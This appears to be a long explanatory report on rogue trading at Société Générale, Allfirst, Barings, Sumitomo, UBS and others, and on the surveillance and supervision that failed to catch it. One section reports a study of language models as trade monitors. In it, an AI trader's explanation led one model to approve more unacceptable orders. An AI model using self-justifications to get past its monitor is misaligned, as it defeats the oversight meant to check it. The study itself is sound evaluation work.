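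JPMorgan reconciled some of its surveillance data every quarter, but left out data directly from exchanges, which staff assumed was a "golden source" that needed no testing. The exchange's records may well have been correct, but JPMorgan had not set up its systems to receive all of them. It could have found the gap by comparing the number of messages the exchange sent with the number the bank's surveillance software received. It discovered the problem in June 2021 while connecting to a new exchange. Nine months earlier, when settling charges over manipulative orders, it had told the CFTC that it monitored more than 40 exchanges.

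Three American regulators penalised JPMorgan in 2024. The OCC (2024), which supervises national banks, fined it $250 million, and the Federal Reserve fined it $98.2 million, according to Banking Dive. The CFTC fined it $200 million but credited $100 million of the other payments towards that, so the total was $448.2 million. The bank said in February 2024 that its nearly complete review of the missing data had found no employee misconduct or harm to clients.

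Two of the regulators have since ended their orders. The Federal Reserve announced the end of its order in December 2025 (Price, 2025, *Fed Terminates 3 Actions Against Credit Suisse, JPMorgan*), and the OCC ended its own on 30 March 2026 (*Order Terminating the Consent Order*, 2026). Incomplete data remains a wider problem. Reed Smith, a law firm, lists it among the surveillance failings that the FCA has found at British firms.

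### Language models as monitors

Language models could read a whole conversation instead of searching it for phrases, or explain why a trade looks suspicious. The FCA speech *Composing the future* describes an event where firms tested AI models meant to improve surveillance and reduce false positives. The FCA welcomes such tools, including language models, if firms govern and test them properly, and it holds firms responsible for how the models behave. A-Team Insight, an industry publisher, says in a webinar advertisement that language models are moving "from pilot to production" and that surveillance teams are seeing "tangible results", but it gives no error rates.

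In *ReguSim*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how well four current language models recognised market manipulation. They generated 900 test records, half of them manipulative, covering five patterns such as placing large orders and then cancelling them. For comparison, they tested a set of fixed rules and logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier they had trained on 900 other labelled records. The language models received no training examples.

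| Monitor | Manipulative records found | Share of alerts that were correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 60% | 71% |
| Claude Fable | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77% | 62% | 62% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71% | 63% | 61% |
| Fixed rules | 72% | 80% | 70% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 90% | 89% |

The language models would do much worse in a bank, where honest records vastly outnumber dishonest ones. Claude Fable's results imply that it flagged about a quarter of the innocent records. At that rate, it would flag about 1,250 honest traders in the earlier example. Even logistic regression would flag about 480. The scores in the table come from records with neutral account names. The models scored 8 to 18 percentage points higher when the names hinted at each account's role, so a test with such names can make a monitor look better than it is.

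In another experiment, Luo and colleagues asked the models to judge orders from an AI trader in a simulated market. Claude Fable approved 8 of 128 unacceptable orders when given only the rules, the account and the order, and 19 when also given the trader's explanation. Telling it explicitly to check the order reduced this to 2. The explanation had no clear effect on the other three models. A bank that uses a language model to review trades should therefore have it check the records before it receives the trader's explanation.

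Models that learn from examples of employee misconduct can score higher. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) cites an F1 of 0.894 for one such model on CERT, a widely used collection of employee computer logs. But *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) points out that CERT's employees are simulated and their misconduct is scripted. Real rogue traders are likely to be less predictable.

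### Privacy and evasion

Surveillance covers thousands of people whom nobody suspects, and false alerts make it more intrusive. If the bank in the earlier example read the private messages of everyone it flagged, it would read those of about 50 honest people to find one rogue. An alert could also damage an honest trader's career. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* warns that people could take research on these models as support for allegations against workers, and separates claims about a model's predictions from claims about a person. Banks can make the same distinction by recording what triggered an alert without calling the trader a suspect.

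Banks can also replace names with codes until there is a good reason to identify someone. *Can Language Models Identify Shadow Trading Targets?* (2026) considers this approach for market-wide trading records. Using codes addresses the objection to holding personal information in bulk, but the paper argues that public disclosures cannot show in advance when investigators should identify a trader. A bank can make that decision more easily because it can choose a specific trigger, such as a counterparty denying that a trade exists. It can also finish checking its own trade records before anyone reads private messages.

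Traders may also learn to avoid detection. Travis Klein knew the threshold below which Macquarie's product control staff would not question his backdated trades. Neyret and colleagues add that rules based on past frauds are poor at catching new ones. Banks can keep thresholds secret and change them, but traders can still work them out by seeing which trades staff question. Checks against brokers' and counterparties' records are harder to evade.

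Evading these checks also takes effort. If a bank questioned every unconfirmed trade above €1 million, a trader would have to keep each false trade below that threshold to avoid questions. Hiding a €49 billion position like Kerviel's would then take at least 49,000 false trades at once, compared with the 947 he used in two and a half years.

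## Following up warnings

Bank staff noticed something wrong with Jérôme Kerviel's trades dozens of times before anyone discovered what it was. An alert is useful only if someone finds out whether the trade behind it is real. Since most alerts have innocent causes, staff need a routine for resolving each one.

Suppose clerks find a gap of €50 million between two sets of accounts and trace it to one trader's forwards. A sound routine has five steps:

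1. Name one owner, who works outside the trading desk and keeps the case until it is settled. Forwarding the alert to another department does not end that responsibility.
2. Obtain evidence that does not come from the trader. Here the owner phones the counterparty.
3. Set a deadline, such as the end of the next working day. If the owner misses it, the case goes to a more senior manager automatically.
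4. Escalate by size and repetition. A clerk might settle a gap of €50,000 alone, but the head of risk should hear of €50 million the same day. A third small alert about the same trader in a month should also go higher.
5. Record why the matter is closed, and attach the evidence. "Trade cancelled" is not a reason, because it leaves open why the trade was there.

The outside evidence matters most. Without it, the other steps only bring the trader's explanation to more senior people.

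### The alerts at Société Générale

Société Générale counted 74 alerts about Kerviel between June 2006 and January 2008. It linked 39 directly to the fraud and 25 indirectly, and found no link for the other ten. The bank's interim report, three months earlier, listed 75, while FX Markets' *Kerviel acted alone* gives 93. The total depends on what counts as an alert. The bank counted email exchanges in which control staff raised an anomaly in his trades, so it could count one problem several times and might miss one raised by phone.

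One series concerned false trades between Kerviel's main trading book and ClickOptions, a subsidiary of the bank. Accountants compared the two companies' results and found these differences in 2007:

| Month of alert | Difference in results |
|---|---|
| January | €7 million |
| April | €7 million |
| May | €242 million |
| June | €1.1 billion and €0.5 billion |
| July | €0.8 billion |

The accountants asked the operations division to explain the differences, as their procedure required. Operations blamed an error in the counterparty's name, and the accountants did not tell their own managers, even when the amounts passed €1 billion. A wrong name was a poor explanation for five alerts in seven months about the same book and subsidiary, though it might have explained one small difference.

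Another alert did reach senior people. In April 2007 staff found a €95 million gap between the front office's figures and the accounts, €88 million of it from three index futures with a "pending" counterparty, and raised it at a meeting of the accounts committee. The managers two and three levels above Kerviel heard in April and May about anomalies he could not explain coherently, but neither reacted. In May, Kerviel sent two forged emails to an employee who was pursuing the problem. A call to either supposed sender would have exposed the forgery.

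Kerviel caused one alert himself in December 2007, when he asked why his brokerage commissions were so high. The amount, €1.2 million, also surprised the operations staff, but they only checked that it matched the invoices.

### Why following procedure was not enough

The bank's investigators found only three cases in which staff had failed to follow procedure when handling the alerts. PwC (2008), which reviewed the controls for the bank's board, found that staff who did their jobs still missed the fraud because they confused clearing a discrepancy with checking whether the explanation for it was true. When Kerviel cancelled a false trade, the records agreed again and staff treated the task as complete.

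The bank also had no systematic way to bring alerts together. About a dozen teams handled them, and Kerviel varied his false trades so that he seldom had to deal with the same people. Market-risk staff raised 25 of the 74 alerts. They attributed these to recurring problems with recording trades, told Kerviel and his managers, and made sure that the figures returned to normal.

After the fraud, the bank designed new checks that automatically involve the supervisors of both the trader and the person doing the checking. Someone also has to verify that staff escalate problems on time. PwC judged that the new escalation procedure was in place by the end of April 2008, but recommended that the fixed-income division define more clearly how staff close an alert. This matters because staff had let Kerviel continue by closing alerts too easily.

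### Eurex's letters

In November 2007 Eurex, the exchange where Kerviel traded German index futures, sent Société Générale two letters about his activity. In one question, Eurex cited purchases of 6,000 futures in two hours, worth nearly €1.2 billion. This was almost ten times his desk's limit on its net position, so someone at the bank should have asked what the purchases were hedging.

To check Kerviel's explanations, the compliance department passed them to his direct manager. The manager, the only one of Kerviel's superiors who knew about the letters, did not react. The bank's answers contradicted Eurex about the direction of the positions and left some questions partly unanswered. Eurex was wrong about the direction, but the disagreement was a good reason to compare its records with the bank's. In its second reply, on 10 December, the bank offered a conference call, but Eurex did not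 respond.

Accounts of the episode differ. *Eurex warned Société Générale of suspect Kerviel trades in November* (Clark, 2008) quotes the Paris prosecutor as saying that Kerviel answered the bank's questions with a fake document. None of the seven forged emails that the bank identified dates from November or December, though he could have forged something else. According to Baseline, a French newspaper reported that a German market-surveillance official thought the bank must have known about the deals. The bank replied that Eurex had not asked about Kerviel's overall position or his margin calls. That is a weak defence, because the bank could have checked both without being asked, starting with the deposits that his main account required at its futures broker.

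The broker, Fimat, belonged to Société Générale and had begun its own inquiry that month because income at a desk Kerviel used was growing so fast. The inquiry recommended that Fimat and the bank examine the growth in orders together. Fimat's managers thought this was premature, and the inquiry was unfinished when the fraud came to light.

### How the fraud came to light

On 7 January 2008, the eight false forwards that Kerviel had moved to an outside broker's name showed up in the bank's daily risk report. When a support employee asked about them the next day, Kerviel replied that they represented options processed late and money he owed the counterparty. The employee later admitted not understanding the answer. Kerviel cancelled the trades on 9 January, and staff closed the alert the following morning.

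Meanwhile, accountants were calculating how much capital the bank had needed at the end of 2007, using data that still contained the eight trades. On 15 January one of them found that the trades added about €3 billion to the risk-weighted assets on which the requirement depended. Cancelling the trades in January did not settle whether they belonged in the December figures. The accountant asked Kerviel about them, could not understand his reply either, and took the problem to a manager.

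Kerviel's explanations nearly worked again. On 16 January, operations staff vouched for the trades because they had received confirmations that he had forged. At a meeting the next day, he learned that the calculated figure was so high because the broker had no collateral agreement. He then said the real counterparty was a different bank, which cut the figure to about €390 million. This time his questioners asked for a signed contract or other formal proof.

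On Friday 18 January a colleague in the trading division went to see Kerviel because he was surprised by the size of the trades and that the counterparty was a broker. Kerviel produced another forged confirmation. At a meeting that evening, someone offered to call a contact at the supposed counterparty on Saturday. The call showed that the trade was fictitious, and by Sunday the bank had found the €49 billion position.

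The same call on 8 January would have taken a few minutes. If Kerviel built the position at an even pace from 2 to 18 January, he added about €30 billion of it after giving the answer that nobody understood.

### Questions from outside Allfirst and Barings

In March 2000, Citibank asked the treasurer of Allied Irish Banks, Allfirst's parent, whether Allfirst could cover a payment of more than $1 billion. He said yes and only then had the matter checked. According to Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz and Promontory Financial Group, a member of his staff asked Allfirst's risk-assessment department to inquire discreetly, which limited what it could find out. The department reported that the net amount was harmless, and neither bank pursued the matter further.

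In late May 2001 a market source told Allied Irish Banks that Allfirst was trading currencies very heavily. Michael Buckley, the group's chief executive, phoned Allfirst's treasurer, David Cronin, without telling Allfirst's other senior executives. Cronin replied in writing that there had been "no unusual or extra large transactions" in the previous two weeks and that daily turnover averaged $159 million, and Allied Irish Banks was satisfied with his answer.

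Yet on a single day earlier that month John Rusnak had made four trades worth about $1.6 billion, as much as ten days of trading at Cronin's average. Buckley had asked the executive responsible for the trading, and had no independent figure to check the answer against. According to Cronin's memo, 90% of the dealing went through accounts at Citibank and Bank of America. Either bank could have supplied a list of trades to check it against.

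Allfirst had also closed an earlier warning on the basis of a promise. In April 1999 the back office reported that it could not get confirmations for Rusnak's prime-brokerage trades. Cronin temporarily suspended Rusnak's use of those accounts, and Rusnak's supervisors promised to review every trade and the reason for it. The investigators found no evidence that they did. If Allfirst had set a date to check a sample of the completed reviews, it would have learned within weeks whether the reviews were being done.

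Cronin eventually prompted the discovery. In January 2002 he saw that December's currency turnover had been $25 billion, more than seven times what his own average implied, and decided to close Rusnak's positions. A back-office supervisor heard about this, asked whether Rusnak was still trading, and found the unconfirmed options.

*Not Just One Man* describes two letters that the Singapore exchange sent to Barings in January 1995. In one, sent on 11 January, the exchange queried a margin shortfall in the hidden account, 88888, and complained that Barings' staff could not explain it while Nick Leeson was away. Simon Jones, the regional operations manager, let Leeson draft the reply, even though Jones already knew from the August 1994 audit that Leeson had too much control over the records.

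On 27 January the Singapore exchange asked for assurance that Barings could meet its margin calls. The bank's London office helped provide it, believing that opposite positions in Japan hedged the ones in Singapore. A statement from the Osaka exchange would have shown that most of the Japanese positions did not exist.

### The review that UBS dropped

After Société Générale's loss, a 2008 review at UBS proposed a closer look at exchange-traded funds. UBS dropped the proposal in December 2010 because internal auditors had recently audited the desk.

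An audit of a desk may not resolve a concern raised by a fraud review. Before accepting the audit as a substitute, someone at UBS should have listed the ways Kerviel hid his trades and checked that the auditors had tested for each. Deferred dates would have been near the top of the list. UBS had stopped confirming trades with such dates by then, so testing a few could have exposed the gap before Kweku Adoboli made most of his losses.

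### Warnings about Sumitomo's copper trader

Outsiders had doubts about Yasuo Hamanaka for about five years before his employer, Sumitomo, removed him. He ran its copper trading in Tokyo and was nicknamed "Mr Five Percent" for his team's supposed share of the world market. He and an earlier manager had begun hiding losses in the mid-1980s, and Hamanaka kept trading to recover them after the manager left.

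His main method was to buy copper and copper futures, which could push up the price. On the London Metal Exchange, a trader who has sold futures must either deliver copper from an approved warehouse or buy back the contracts. Suppose sellers owe 100,000 tonnes and the warehouses hold 120,000, of which one firm owns 110,000. The sellers can get only 10,000 tonnes from anyone else, so the firm has great power over the price of the remaining 90,000.

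This takes a lot of money, and Hamanaka had unusual freedom to raise it. He dealt directly with brokers, arranged credit in Sumitomo's name, and forged his superiors' signatures on documents authorising his dealings. Sumitomo later alleged in lawsuits that Chase Manhattan and J.P. Morgan had lent him large sums disguised as copper swaps. If so, these loans resembled the ones Rusnak disguised as options. Sumitomo could have limited his borrowing by having its finance department approve each broker and credit line and confirm every balance with the lender.

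In 1991 David Threlkeld, a metals trader, told the London Metal Exchange that Hamanaka had asked him to confirm trades that had never taken place. This was a much stronger warning than a rumour about heavy trading, because an honest trader has no reason to want a false confirmation. Hamanaka went on trading for another five years. In 1993 the exchange temporarily limited the premium for immediate delivery of copper. This gave sellers some relief but could not establish whether Sumitomo had approved his positions. Someone senior at Sumitomo and outside the copper team needed to get statements from all his brokers to find that out.

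In late 1995, American and British regulators asked Sumitomo about its copper trading. The company began an internal inquiry but left Hamanaka in his job until May 1996, and he confessed in June. Sumitomo first put the loss at $1.8 billion, but it rose to $2.6 billion after copper prices fell and the company closed his positions.

In a May 1998 order, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission found that Sumitomo, acting through Hamanaka and with an American copper merchant, had built a dominant position in copper and copper futures and driven prices to artificial levels in late 1995. Sumitomo neither admitted nor denied the findings. It agreed to pay a $125 million penalty and set aside another $25 million to compensate people the manipulation had harmed.

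## Managers who protect profitable traders

Sumitomo left Yasuo Hamanaka in his job for months after regulators began asking about his copper trading. Managers at other firms also gave successful traders more freedom than the evidence justified. They trusted these traders because they made high profits, even when nobody could explain how.

### Profits too large for the job

Managers at Barings acknowledged at one point that Nick Leeson's arbitrage produced over 60% of the revenue from the bank's worldwide derivatives business, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia. They also believed it carried little risk. Competition usually keeps profits from such arbitrage small, but senior managers thought Leeson had discovered a "money machine" (Davis, 1995, *Instead of biting the bullet and accepting the loss*).

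A rough calculation would have cast doubt on this. Leeson reported a profit of £10 million, or about ¥1.55 billion, in one week, according to The Independent's *Barings like `Mad Hatter's tea party'*. If he had made 10 index points, or ¥5,000, on every Nikkei future he traded in Singapore, he would have needed 310,000 contracts. The whole Singapore exchange normally traded about 130,000 a week, and 10 points was twenty times the average price gap that Brown and Steenbeek found between Singapore and Osaka. He also had authority to arbitrage bond futures, which might have explained some of the profit, but a manager who did this calculation would have wanted to see the trades.

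Revenue on Kweku Adoboli's desk at UBS also rose sharply. According to the FSA, it was $9 million for all of 2010, $21 million for the first quarter of 2011 and $52 million by the second quarter. The FSA does not specify whether the last figure covers three months or six. If it covers six, the desk made $31 million in the second quarter, equivalent to gaining 1% on its entire $50 million overnight limit every trading day. Some of this could have come from customers or from positions that offset each other. The desk's managers did not enquire, although revenue had grown several times more than the risk limits.

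At Société Générale, Jérôme Kerviel declared earnings of €43 million for 2007, six times as much as in 2006. He was one of seven people working for the desk's manager, and he accounted for 59% of the desk's earnings. He attributed €25 million of this to a strategy he had begun only in July, which involved other banks' turbo warrants. These are options that expire early if the underlying asset's price crosses a set barrier. Kerviel bought warrants that were close to their barrier and sold index futures as a hedge. If the index opened below the barrier the next morning, the warrants expired but the futures made a profit.

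After the fraud, Société Générale's investigators reconstructed these trades one by one from records that had been in the bank's database all along. Kerviel and a colleague had hedged €916 million of warrants and earned about 0.6%, or €5.5 million, of which Kerviel's share was about €3.1 million. At that margin, he would have needed €4.2 billion of trades to earn €25 million. The bank found that none of the four levels of managers above him had examined his earnings in detail or asked anyone else to.

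### Breaches that managers excused

Kerviel's first manager on the desk tolerated the "spiel" bets that Kerviel opened and closed within a day, although Kerviel was too junior to make them. Investigators found no formal record of any limit on these bets. In July 2005 the manager discovered that Kerviel had also held about €10 million of Allianz shares overnight without a hedge. He reprimanded Kerviel informally but did not find the fictitious trades that hid the position.

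The bets the manager tolerated were tiny compared with the €49 billion position of January 2008, but the investigators thought this tolerance had let Kerviel operate more freely. It may also have made Kerviel's later profits less surprising to his superiors, who were used to him earning money outside his assigned job. The investigators could not ask the manager for his side because he had left the bank.

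At UBS, Adoboli's desk broke its limits four times between 23 June and 15 July 2011. On one occasion, the desk's supervisor congratulated the traders on that day's profit, but he also told them that they needed permission to exceed the limit and informed his own supervisor. On another, Adoboli asked a supervisor for permission to hold a larger position overnight. According to the FSA, managers took no specific action over the other two breaches.

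Congratulating the trader was a mistake, even with the reminder. A trader who breaks a limit and makes money has taken the same risk as one who breaks it and loses money. If managers praise the first and discipline the second, traders learn that they can break limits as long as they make money.

### How Rusnak silenced the back office

John Rusnak's status at Allfirst gave him power over people who did not work for him. In spring 1999, when the back office complained that it could not confirm some of his trades, he berated its staff and, according to documents from the time, threatened to have them fired. The head of the back office collected emails from several employees about Rusnak's behaviour and took them to the treasurer, David Cronin. Cronin called a meeting and asked everyone to treat each other with respect, but apparently did little else.

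Rusnak's manager, Bob Ray, sometimes reprimanded him for the way he treated the back office but praised his teamwork and interpersonal skills in performance reviews. Wachtell Lipton and Promontory Financial Group found that Ray regularly defended Rusnak against questions and tried to make the risk-assessment department send all its inquiries about Rusnak's trading to Ray instead. This would have let Ray, who was responsible for the profits, decide which questions reached Rusnak.

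The back office believed that managers favoured traders in disputes because traders made the money. Events on 1 February 2002 gave its staff good reason to think so. They had just received Rusnak's forged confirmations and wanted to phone the supposed counterparties. Rusnak said that he was making money for the bank and that they would drive him to quit if they kept questioning him. Ray agreed that the documents looked odd and that the back office should make the calls. But he too warned that Rusnak might quit, and added that losing his profits would force job cuts in the back office.

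Rusnak's profits were small even on paper, and he was hardly a star by the standards of a large bank, but to win his managers' protection he only had to seem more valuable than the people checking him.

### Who was paid for the profits

Rusnak's bonus was in effect 30% of any net trading profit above five times his salary. The last column of the table shows the profit that each bonus implies under this formula.

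| Year | Salary | Bonus | Implied trading profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | $102,000 | None | $510,000 or less |
| 1998 | $104,000 | $128,102 | $947,000 |
| 1999 | $104,000 | $122,441 | $928,000 |
| 2000 | $108,000 | $78,000 | $800,000 |
| 2001 | $112,000 | $220,456 (unpaid) | $1,295,000 |

In 2000, when the formula implies a profit of $800,000, his hidden loss grew by $211 million.

The bonus formula rewarded risk as well as skill. Suppose Rusnak's trading profits were exactly five times his salary and he then made a bet with an equal chance of winning or losing $1 million. If he won, his bonus would rise from zero to $300,000, and if he lost, it would stay at zero. On average, the bet would earn the bank nothing but add $150,000 to his bonus, more than his annual salary. The investigators thought the arrangement might have encouraged him to take greater risks.

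Rusnak's superiors had no such formula. Their pay depended on the profitability of the whole bank, to which currency trading contributed little, so bonuses were probably not why Ray and Cronin protected him.

Barings' draft accounts for 1994 showed a profit of £102 million after the bank had set aside another £102 million for bonuses. Leeson had secretly lost £185 million that year, which would have left only £19 million for profit and bonuses combined. According to Hansard, Gordon Brown, then the opposition's finance spokesman, told Parliament that the official inquiry had found that senior executives' pay throughout the bank depended heavily on derivatives profits. Questioning Leeson's results could therefore have cost his superiors a great deal of money.

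### Four explanations

The financial interest that managers shared with their traders explains Barings well but Allfirst poorly. Kerviel's and Adoboli's managers may also have gained from their traders' reported profits, but the inquiries into those losses focused on supervision, so there is much less evidence about the managers' pay.

Ignorance of the business does not fully explain why managers failed to question traders. Ray was a former bond trader who knew little about currencies and took little interest in them, and Kerviel's new manager, who arrived in April 2007, had no specific knowledge of trading. But Cronin, a former currency trader who had previously managed 40 to 50 traders, also left Rusnak's supervision to Ray. At Barings, the official inquiry concluded that neither the products nor the business was particularly complex. Even managers who don't understand a product can ask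 for an explanation and have someone else check it.

The evidence that managers deferred to successful traders is strongest at Barings and Allfirst. Peter Norris, Barings' former chief executive, told the BBC that managers' "critical faculties were less engaged" because there were profits, The Independent reported. Ron Baker, who had headed the financial products group, said that people sent to fix the controls "were seduced by the commercial success". Both men were defending their reputations by then, so their accounts deserve some caution, but an earlier episode supports them. Singapore's official inspectors found that a draft of the 1994 internal audit had recommended reconciling Leeson's margin payments. Leeson objected that this was unnecessary and cumbersome, a senior manager supported him, and the final report omitted the recommendation.

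At Allfirst, Cronin thought Rusnak was a man of good character, partly because they attended the same church and served on the same school board. The investigators believed that this trust spared Rusnak closer scrutiny.

Overwork is the explanation that best fits Société Générale. The number of front-office staff in Kerviel's area grew from 4 to 23 in two years and trading volumes doubled in 2007, while the middle office was chronically understaffed. Kerviel's first manager left in January 2007, and the bank took two and a half months to replace him. During that time the desk's most senior trader approved most of the monthly earnings without any real check, and in March Kerviel approved the earnings of his own main trading book. By the end of that month his hidden position had reached more than €5 billion. The new manager had little support from his superior, who was busy with the division's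 rapid growth and problems caused by the American mortgage crisis.

These explanations can reinforce each other, since a busy manager who doesn't understand a product has more reason to trust whoever is making money from it. Of the four, deference seems to explain the most. It accounts for the behavior of Cronin, who understood currencies and had little to gain financially, and of the Barings managers who gave way when Leeson objected to a check.

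### What managers could have known at the time

One defence of these managers is that the profits look suspicious only because we know the outcome. Kenneth Clarke, the Chancellor who presented the Barings inquiry to Parliament, said it was "all very well having hindsight" and that the people involved had never imagined they were playing a part in such a scheme. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia, Leeson's authorised arbitrage also helped disguise his unauthorised trading. The arbitrage involved exceptionally large positions in two countries, so large volumes and payments did not surprise his managers.

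Kerviel stood out less than a sixfold increase in earnings suggests. His earnings from trading on the bank's own account ranked only 15th among the 143 traders in his division. Earnings across the group of desks around him rose from €44 million to €159 million in the same year, and without him they would still have tripled, from €37 million to €116 million. At UBS, managers expected the desk's revenue to rise somewhat after it moved to a new division and received higher limits.

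These facts are a fair defence of managers who failed to recognise fraud, but a weaker one of managers who didn't ask where the money came from. Kerviel's managers could see that broker commissions equalled 28% of his main book's earnings before commissions and financing costs, which pointed to far more trading than his job should have required.

Some managers at Allfirst were uneasy. Reported revenue from currency trading more than doubled, from $6.6 million to $13.6 million, but total trading income rose by only about $1.1 million after deducting the cost of funding the trading. Ray noted that Rusnak's earnings did not justify how much of the bank's balance sheet he used. Yet when financial staff and internal auditors asked Ray in early 2001 about the growth in Rusnak's trading, he described the supposed strategy and said it was fairly low risk. He and Cronin then told Rusnak to use less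 of the balance sheet, without finding out why he needed so much.

A later judgment in a case against Barings' former auditors weakens the argument that the warning signs were clear only in hindsight. The High Court held that management should have investigated Leeson's trading and detected the fraud by the end of April 1994, ten months before the collapse, according to Maitland Chambers' *Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand (2003)* (2003). Although the court itself ruled with hindsight, Edward Cerullo at Kidder Peabody acted without it when he had Joseph Jett's unusually large profits investigated.

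### Investigating gains and changing incentives

Kidder's experience is the best evidence that investigating unexpected gains can work, although it is only one case and the firm acted late. Banks should compare a trader's profits with what the job could plausibly earn, because Kerviel's profits were not among the top ten and Rusnak's reported profits were tiny. Someone outside the desk has to make that comparison. Société Générale already required its front office to comment on any daily profit or loss above €500,000, but the desk's manager could delegate this to the trader concerned.

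Deferred pay lets a bank withhold bonuses if the profits turn out to be false. Allfirst discovered Rusnak's fraud four days before it was due to pay his 2001 bonus, and kept the money. It had already paid him about $329,000 in bonuses for the previous three years. If it had held each bonus back for four years, it would have kept that money too.

The money would have covered less than 0.1% of the $691 million loss, so the case for deferral depends on deterrence. Deferral may discourage a trader from hiding a first loss. But a trader who has already hidden one would lose several years of bonuses as well as the job by confessing, which is another reason to keep gambling. Rusnak's case does not show which effect would have been stronger. Wachtell Lipton and Promontory Financial Group recommended a different change to traders' pay, giving managers discretion to consider more than trading results.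 That would have helped little while Ray was writing Rusnak's reviews.

Banks can also stop trading desks from deciding controllers' pay, promotion and dismissal. This would make threats like Rusnak's less credible, and might have helped at UBS, where some middle-office staff hoped to join the front office. But a formal change can achieve little. Allfirst's middle and back offices had once reported to Ray, and the bank moved them under Cronin on a supervisor's recommendation. Ray kept his influence because Cronin too often deferred to him in disputes. The investigators wanted both offices to report to the chief executive through someone with no responsibility for trading profits.

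They also questioned whether Allfirst should have had a trader like Rusnak. They thought a small operation that bets the bank's own money cannot earn enough to pay for the controls it needs, and they suggested that Allied Irish Banks consider ending such trading at Allfirst.

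## Deciding who is responsible after a loss

Calling someone a rogue trader implies that they acted alone and against the firm's wishes. The firm usually announces the loss, so its version comes first, and the trader may dispute it. At his trial in 2010, Jérôme Kerviel said he "hid nothing" from Société Générale, and the bank called him "a liar", according to The Faculty Lounge's *Rogues Versus Scapegoats* (2010). French courts were still ruling on the dispute eight years later.

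### The case against the banks

In *Accounting for Greed* (2000), the American law professor Kimberly Krawiec concludes that bank managers knowingly accept some rogue trading as a cost of the business. She disagrees with commentators who expect banks to stamp it out in their own interest, arguing that managers share in the profits when a successful trader exceeds a limit and so have a reason to allow it. A bank could watch every trade closely enough to prevent this, but the systems would be expensive, and the bank would also have to discourage the independence and appetite for risk that make its traders profitable.

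Salomon Brothers, an American securities firm, changed its pay system after large trading losses in 1994. Employees received up to half their pay in discounted company shares, which they could not sell for five years. Salomon lost 20 of its 200 managing directors, including several top traders, and later dropped the plan.

Krawiec also points to warnings from outside the banks. In *Denial* (2010), a blog post from the last day of Kerviel's trial, she writes that Kidder Peabody ignored several inquiries from the Federal Reserve about Joseph Jett, who by May 1993 accounted for 40–50% of US bond reconstitutions. In March 2002 another bank questioned the size of National Australia Bank's currency options trades. National Australia replied that the other bank did not understand its models, and threatened to stop dealing with it if rumours spread. Less than two years later, National Australia announced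 a loss of A$360 million from unauthorised currency options trading.

Other scholars put less weight on managers' decisions. George Gilligan asked whether the problem lay with Kerviel, his bank or the whole industry. Ian Greener analysed Barings' collapse through the network of people and systems around Nick Leeson, instead of treating it as one man's work.

Krawiec's argument better explains why managers tolerate breaches of risk limits than why they tolerate hidden losses, which earn them nothing. She recognises this, and suggests that managers who have backed a trader find it hard to change their minds. Her evidence that managers choose to tolerate rogue trading is mostly indirect, and she called for empirical tests of the theory. The theory fits Allfirst poorly, because the bank's refusal to spend $10,000 on an independent data feed for a minor business looks like carelessness rather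 than a decision that the saving was worth the risk of losing $691 million.

### The evidence of deception

Kerviel entered 947 fictitious offsetting trades and forged emails, and John Rusnak kept counterfeit confirmations on his computer. They would have had little need to do this if everyone whose approval mattered had already approved of their trading. Daniel Bouton, who headed Société Générale when the fraud was discovered, testified that no bank would knowingly let a trader take such risks. Kerviel's last position of €49 billion exceeded the bank's equity.

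IESE's *Société Générale's costly trade* (2008) reports that Kerviel maintained he only wanted to make money for the bank. FOW's *Lessons from Kerviel*, an editorial in a derivatives trade publication, doubts that his bosses had tacitly approved and likens him to a computer hacker out to beat the system. The €1.5 billion gain he was hiding at the end of 2007 supports these doubts, because managers who tolerated his bets for profit would have wanted that profit in the accounts.

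Forgery alone does not clear a trader's managers, because a trader could deceive the accountants with his manager's approval. But Kerviel's false trades also distorted the figures that his own manager used to check the desk's limit. His managers most likely tolerated small unauthorised bets and failed to follow up warnings, without knowing about his enormous positions. If so, they are responsible for poor supervision but not for the fraud.

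### Kerviel's damages

The French courts answered separate questions about Kerviel's guilt, his debt to the bank and his dismissal.

| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| October 2010 | Paris criminal court | Convicted him, imposed five years in prison with two suspended, and ordered him to pay €4.9 billion |
| October 2012 | Paris Court of Appeal | Upheld the sentence and the damages |
| March 2014 | Court of Cassation, France's highest criminal court | Upheld the conviction but reopened the damages |
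| June 2016 | Paris labour tribunal | Awarded him €450,000 over his dismissal |
| September 2016 | Versailles Court of Appeal | Cut the damages to €1 million |
| September 2018 | Committee that screens requests to review convictions | Refused to reopen the criminal case |
| December 2018 | Paris Court of Appeal | Overturned the labour award |

In its 2014 ruling, the Court of Cassation changed French law by requiring judges to consider whether the victim's own faults had contributed to the loss. Until then, someone who had deliberately committed a crime against property could not reduce the damages by pointing to the victim's carelessness, because offenders were not supposed to profit from their crimes. The ruling left Kerviel's conviction in place but required another court to consider the bank's conduct.

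The Versailles court found that serious failings in the bank's controls had let the fraud develop and the loss grow so large. It held Kerviel partly responsible and ordered him to pay about 0.02% of the loss. That percentage is hard to take as his share of the blame, since it would make the bank 99.98% responsible for a fraud committed against it.

The labour tribunal went furthest in his favour. Its judges wrote that the bank "could not pretend it hadn't long been aware" of his unauthorised trades, according to General Counsel News' *Rogue Trader Who Cost His Bank $7B Wins $500K for Wrongful Dismissal*, and reasoned that it could not fault him for conduct it had tolerated. This argument applies only to the small bets that his first manager excused.

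The Versailles judgment also revived a tax dispute. Société Générale had deducted the loss from its taxable profits, saving it about €2.2 billion in tax, according to press reports. French companies can normally deduct the cost of an employee's fraud, but may lose that right if failings by their managers led to the loss. The tax authorities later told the bank they intended to refuse the deduction. The bank maintained that the judgment did not affect its tax position and said it would defend the deduction in court.

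Kerviel still attracts public sympathy over his finances. In July 2026 he refused offers of help with his debt, according to Purepeople's *Face à sa dette historique, Jérôme Kerviel refuse catégoriquement une aide financière* (2026).

### Adoboli's trial and the fine on UBS

English law defines fraud by abuse of position as dishonestly abusing a role in which one is expected to protect someone else's financial interests. Evidence about the culture at UBS could therefore help Kweku Adoboli only if it convinced the jury that he had acted honestly. He testified that colleagues on his desk knew about his hidden pool of profits, which he called his "umbrella", and that managers had pushed traders to take more risk.

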